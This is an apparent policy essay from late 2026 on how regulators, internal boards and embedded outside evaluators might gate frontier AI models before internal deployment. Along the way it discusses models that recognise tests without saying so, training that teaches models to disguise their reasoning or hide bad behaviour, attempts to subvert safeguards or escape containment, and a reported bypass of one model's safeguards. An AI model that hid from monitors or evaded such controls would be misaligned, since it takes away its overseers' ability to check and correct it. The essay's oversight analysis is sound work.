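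OpenAI's 28 September 2026 proposal on safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs is the clearest attempt so far to describe what evidence a developer should have before a model acts at all. But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An employee's first use of the finished model would need some other justification.

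Several of the guidelines respond to the problems with testing. Developers would track how often a model recognises a test, and block the run if the rate crossed a set threshold. They would also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades it, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise its thoughts. METR had praised OpenAI for a similar practice in June. A threshold for test recognition is a good idea, but the easiest thing to count is how often a model mentions a test, so a model that recognised tests without mentioning them would pass.

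The same circularity arises here. OpenAI recommends attacking its own sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier training runs, "subject to a safety analysis", so the developer would need some evidence that a checkpoint was safe to use before using it to test the sandbox. OpenAI has doubts about matching the rigour of aviation because, it says, new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which means that evidence about one model carries over poorly to the next.

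thezvi called the full version a good aspirational list and thought that carrying it out would put the industry miles ahead of where it was. He doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worried about the habit of listing risks one by one. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Gulfstream's experience supports him on this point, because the pilots recovered from both of the G650's unexplained rolls before the crash at Roswell.

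Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and train only if it can keep that guarantee. Heelan's standard is closer to how the NRC treats fuel loading. thezvi would accept some damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, but not if the damage had no upper limit.

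Three days before the proposal, Cotra (2026) raised a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of outsiders verifying safety cases was premature. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. Drug regulators could write a standard formula for a first dose because they had many earlier drugs to compare, but AI developers don't yet publish anything equivalent.

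OpenAI has since narrowed what it would ask a developer to prove. Under its plan for capability thresholds, published around 1 December, the conditions for passing the first threshold would centre on how well people can monitor the model, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve (InfoCom). Showing that people can monitor a model is a more modest claim than showing that it is safe, and probably easier to test, since researchers can plant misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch.

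Outsiders will soon examine some of this evidence. Under agreements that OpenAI announced in November, Transluce, a research organisation, will review the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests and see some of its safety case documents. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that tough testing does not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo can check the claim about internal use only for models that OpenAI's staff have already used.

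## Who decides, what limits follow, and what happens when the model changes

Someone has to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough. A drug trial may begin if the FDA does not object within thirty days, whereas an aircraft needs a signed certificate and a reactor needs a formal finding that it meets every criterion in its licence.

### Three decisions applied to internal deployment

Suppose a law required clearance before a developer connected a new model to tools or a network.

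Under the drug rule, the developer would submit a description of the model, its test results and the planned use, then wait thirty days. If Anthropic had filed on 24 February 2026, when it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use, staff could have started using it on 26 March, 12 days before the company announced the model. If the law copied the FDA's grounds for a clinical hold, the regulator could also stop the use for lack of information. A cautious agency could hold almost all new models on that ground, because so little is certain about them. An agency with too few reviewers would miss the deadline and let them through.

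The June 2026 executive order also has a thirty-day period, during which the government can test a model that its developer has volunteered. Staff can keep using the model in the meantime, and the developer may release it whatever the testers find. The thirty-day period for an IND, by contrast, bars use of the drug and can end in a hold.

Under the aircraft rule, an inspector would check that the model's permissions and sandbox matched the application, then sign a certificate. The FAA issues a separate certificate for each aircraft because each could have its own faults. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so one certificate could cover them all. But the copies run in different sandboxes and networks, and the containment failed in the Hugging Face attack, so a certificate would have to cover the surroundings as well as the model. An agency short of AI specialists would probably delegate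 the inspections to company staff, as the FAA does, and those employees would then be judging their employer's model.

Under the reactor rule, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of tests and pass marks before training, and the regulator would later decide whether the model had met them all. Some tests would be easy to write, such as requiring network barriers to withstand a week of attacks by a specified model, or monitors to catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour. Nobody can yet write a reliable test for whether a model deceives its developer, since the model may recognise that it is being tested. The list would either leave out that question or include a test that proves little. Speed would also be a problem. The NRC needed only five days to make its finding for Vogtle Unit 3 because its inspectors had followed the construction for years.

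| | Silence after 30 days | Certificate | Formal finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the regulator does nothing | Staff may use the model | Staff must wait | Staff must wait |
| Basis for the decision | The developer's account of its tests and plans | An inspection of permissions and containment | Criteria fixed before training |
| Limits that fit best | Numbers and tasks set out in the plan | Where the model may run, and for what purpose | Stages, with a review between them |
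| A new checkpoint | Amendment if it goes beyond the plan | New certificate | Developer screens it and refers larger changes |
| Main weakness for AI | Too few reviewers to read in time | Delegates judge their employer's model | Nobody can write some of the criteria |

### Limits on users, tasks, tools and time

Tight limits can make up for weak evidence, as they do with a first dose or a test flight. For AI, Stix and colleagues suggest that access should narrow as models become more capable. Security researchers might have full access to a new model while product and sales teams have little or none. They list technical ways to enforce this, including caps on requests, access passes that expire, separate networks and activity logs. Two people might have to authorise a sensitive action together, as with nuclear weapons. A company could also cap the share of critical code that a model writes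 on its own.

A first permission for a model with tools might look like this:

- Users: 50 named employees, and no more than 300 agent runs before a review.
- Tasks: writing and testing code for ordinary products, but not for training the next model.
- Tools: a sandbox and copies of selected code, with no live internet connection.
- Duration: 30 days, after which access ends unless someone renews it.

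The numbers are illustrative, but each limit has a precedent. An IND protocol states the number of subjects, an experimental certificate names the purpose, and the FAA's flight test area keeps a prototype away from people on the ground. The limit on agent runs matters more than the limit on employees, because one person can start hundreds of agents.

The time limit is easier to enforce in software than in aviation. A pilot can still fly an aircraft whose certificate has expired, whereas an expired access pass stops working automatically. But the developer issues the passes and keeps the logs, so an inspector would need to see both.

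### When a new checkpoint needs a new decision

If a developer moved its staff to a new checkpoint every week and each checkpoint needed thirty days' notice, four or five notices would be pending at any time, and staff would always be using a model at least a month old. The developer might then switch less often and make larger changes each time, which would make testers more likely to miss something.

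Drug and reactor rules avoid this by sorting changes. A sponsor can raise the dose in planned steps without filing anything, while a different active ingredient generally means a new IND. Under section 50.59, reactor owners judge for themselves which changes are big enough to need the NRC's approval. A rule for models could borrow from both:

1. The developer forecasts in its first notice how much the model will improve with further training. If a checkpoint stays within the forecast, the developer only records it, with its hash.
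2. If the developer wants more users, new tools or a new kind of task, it files an amendment. The change takes effect once the regulator has received it and an independent board has approved it.
3. If a checkpoint exceeds the forecast, or behaves in a way the original analysis did not consider, the developer files a new notice and waits again.

A developer should also be able to withdraw tools or replace a misbehaving checkpoint with a safer one without waiting for approval, as a drug sponsor can when volunteers face an immediate hazard. But further training meant to remove a bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it, so a developer should not assume that a corrected checkpoint needs less testing.

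It is hard to tell when a change to a model goes beyond the forecast. Nuclear industry guidance numerically defines a "minimal" increase in the consequences of an accident, but AI has no accepted equivalent. A model's hacking ability might jump while its general test scores barely change. Carpenter and Ezell add that fine-tuning a model, or wrapping new software around it, can change the risk without creating a new model. They also point out that a newly trained model nearly identical to an old one might not deserve to count as new.

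Letting a developer decide which of its model changes need review risks the kind of mistake that Southern California Edison made at San Onofre. Requiring the developer to write down its reasons would at least let a regulator check them. Reactor owners send the NRC summaries of their changes at least every two years, which would be far too slow for AI models that developers replace within months.

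### What an "FDA for AI" would need

All of this assumes that a regulator with a veto suits AI. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell tried to work out what people mean when they ask for an "FDA for AI". They call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The step need not be a sale, so the IND counts. A duty to publish test results doesn't count if no decision depends on them, so California's transparency reports don't qualify.

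Testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator needs the results, so it has a reason to check how firms run the tests. Firms test more because the regulator is likely to be harder to satisfy than their own managers. A drug company also has a reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator, since much of its future profit depends on unapproved products. An AI developer that releases several models a year would be in the same position.

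Carpenter and Ezell see several ways the method fits AI badly. One is that a regulator has to know what the product is. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but developers and their customers keep altering models, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

A second difficulty is uncertainty about harm. Drug reviewers can estimate the probability of liver damage. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such risks from cases where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. AI may be worse still, because nobody has imagined some of the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

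Harm from a model built in a country with loose rules will spread to other countries, so common minimum rules matter more for AI than for drugs. Some people fear that strict countries would lose their developers. Carpenter and Ezell reply that European drug regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, moved towards its standards and not the other way round. But early drug trials have recently been moving to Australia and China, which is evidence against this argument, at least for the first human dose.

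Some of these problems are smaller for internal deployment, since few companies train frontier models and no customers are altering the product. Others are worse, because staff replace checkpoints quickly and outsiders see very little. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it involves hospitals, doctors and an ethics board, but an AI company can test a model, or skip the test, without anyone outside knowing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the owners of large data centres could notice a big training run, but the owners would have more trouble telling a safety test from ordinary use.

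Even the FDA struggles to enforce companies' promises after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator would do well to require the important tests before staff start using a model rather than afterward.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. The FDA's powers grew in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them after they had gone on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. On this view, governments can start with registration, reporting and better tests, and learn from them whether a veto would work. In an earlier preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter argued that a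 government could adopt parts of the FDA's method without building a whole agency, and that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the main weakness of this approach, which is that governments may not get a second attempt if the worst harms come first.

### Where to put the gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes a more confident case for applying the FDA's method to AI. The British institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It wanted to copy the FDA's scrutiny that increases with risk and novelty, its contact with developers from early on, its wide access to their data, and its placing of the burden of proof on them. It recommended that developers notify regulators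 of large training runs and that models pass an approval gate before reaching the market, the point at which it thought risks could most obviously multiply. It also warned that compliance costs could favour big companies, and that the FDA is used to judging products with narrow uses.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, where an agency can check that a product is safe and works as intended. For base models it sees "potentially intractable challenges", chiefly identifying every possible harm in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which looks for risks to a whole system, may be a better guide there.

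Internal deployment falls between a base model and an application. The model can do almost anything, but the regulator knows which company is using it and on whose computers. A request to let one team use one checkpoint for coding in one sandbox is close to an application, and a reviewer can think through what might go wrong. If the permission covers whatever staff want to do, AI Now's doubt applies in full. Narrow limits would therefore make the review easier and reduce the damage from a mistake.

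AI Now argues that regulators have the most power just before a product reaches the market, because a drug company that fails review then cannot sell its drug. It found no equivalent checkpoint for AI companies. A checkpoint before internal use might give regulators similar power, since a developer that can't use its newest model for its own research risks falling behind those that can. That risk would also give the developer a strong reason to cheat.

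AI Now sees the production of information as the FDA's other great achievement. Companies learned much of what they know about how drugs work because they needed evidence to get them approved. A similar requirement for evidence would be valuable for internal models, which the public knows least about, but only if the regulator published some of what it received.

### The models held back in summer 2026

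In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon retreated from this, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control post that opposes the idea. In June the government held back two models even though it had no such system.

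The US export control directive of 12 June covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing. The libertarian Cato Institute reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the White House's request.

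Sexton and Cato both object that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous, or what later made them safe enough. Sexton writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 and faced no such order. He asks whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War influenced the decision, but offers no evidence that it did.

Sexton proposes mandatory review before public release. Decisions would be reversible, expire after a set time, and come with as much published reasoning as possible. He cites cars, medicines and nuclear energy as precedents, though cars are a poor one because American manufacturers certify their own. Cato considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but better in some ways than the existing "licensing system in disguise", because the FDA must decide on technical grounds and companies can challenge its decisions. Cato wants Congress to write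 a law limited to significant risks.

Cato also claims that companies refusing the government's voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But in Cato's own account, Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing and received assurances that the model was safe. If so, taking the tests did not protect the company, which is a different and arguably worse problem than retaliation for refusing them.

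Out of Control focuses more on the harm from delay. Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The post argues that officials get blamed when an approved drug does harm, but not when patients die waiting for one. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a model stays current.

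That contrast overstates the FDA's share of the delay. The 10 to 15 years start with the drug's discovery and include years of the company's own research and trials. The delays before an IND better support the post's argument, since they come partly from unclear FDA requirements.

The post also objects that big companies can afford paperwork that start-ups can't, and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional. Both objections are weaker against a rule requiring approval for internal use, which would mostly affect the few large companies that train frontier models. It would govern whether a company's agents may run commands on a network, not what the public may read. Courts have not settled the constitutional question.

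Sexton, Cato and Out of Control all focus mainly on public release. The June directive may have come closer to regulating internal use than any of their proposals, because a ban on access by foreign nationals could also cover a developer's own foreign employees.

### Who would do the reviewing

The obvious American reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models voluntarily. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million. For comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and £90 million a year, while the country's aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million. Banking takes far more people, with over 60,000 bank examiners working for American government agencies in 2022, according to Carpenter and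 Ezell.

The effect of understaffing would depend on the form of the agency's decision. If silence means permission, the agency would approve models that its staff had not reviewed. If developers need a formal finding, it would block them until it caught up, and the companies would press Congress to abolish the rule. If it issues certificates, it would rely increasingly on delegates. A law could reduce the number of unreviewed approvals by letting the agency extend the thirty-day limit once, with written reasons.

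Industry fees could pay for more staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees to keep a regulator independent. AI Now is warier because the FDA must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them some leverage over it.

Private auditors are another option. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, the government would license organisations to check developers' safety claims. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even during development. Sexton likes the idea but sees two weaknesses. The developers would pay their own auditors, and nobody would have to decide before release whether to block a model. The FDA, FAA and NRC each make that decision for the products they regulate.

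### Boards and evaluators inside the company

Stix and colleagues proposed that companies themselves control staff access to their models. A team of employees would test the model, set the technical limits and write a report. A separate board would read the report, could consult outside experts, and would decide whether staff could use the model, who could use it and for what. Afterwards it would review usage every day and audit permissions, especially after a near miss.

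The closest equivalent in drug trials to the AI board that Stix and colleagues propose is the institutional review board, an ethics board. Both separate the decision from the people who want to go ahead. Stix and colleagues would prefer to have outsiders on the AI board, while an ethics board must have at least one. The AI board's daily reviews would be much more frequent than an ethics board's yearly check. But federal rules require an ethics board's approval, and the FDA separately reviews the same trial, whereas the AI board would exist only because the company had set it up. Stix and colleagues concede that a company might overrule or disband it, and point to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost most of its members when he returned days later.

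Ethics boards also include someone whose main interests are not scientific. AI companies could usefully copy this, because most of the people an internal model could harm are not AI researchers and don't work for the company. Stix and colleagues go further and suggest that once models become a matter of national security, government officials might eventually fill the board's seats, which would make it close to a regulator.

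By the end of 2026 companies had done more about outside evaluators than about boards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding them in companies. Testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't check those by querying the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become such an evaluator, but the argument is sound.

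Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

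Publication was the hardest point to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

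OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are weaker in some respects. thezvi welcomes them and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

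These evaluators see more than any outsider did a year earlier, and their reports could embarrass a company into changing course, but they cannot stop it from using a model. NRC inspectors at a power plant can report a problem to an agency that can shut the plant down, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators and can decline to renew the agreements.

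### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that asks each company to set up its own controls and safety team, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee check that the company fixes any problems. None of this is legally enforceable, and the government has little ability to check the results itself.

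The accord could still gain some legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter if someone sues a developer for negligence. When the accord was signed, Washington was also considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

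After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the AI accord had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They were also to announce by the same date a process for internal controls, meant to keep models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

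These deadlines are all calendar dates, so none depends on what a company is about to do with a model. A signatory could hire its auditor on time and connect a new checkpoint to its internal network the same afternoon, before the auditor had examined the checkpoint or the network.
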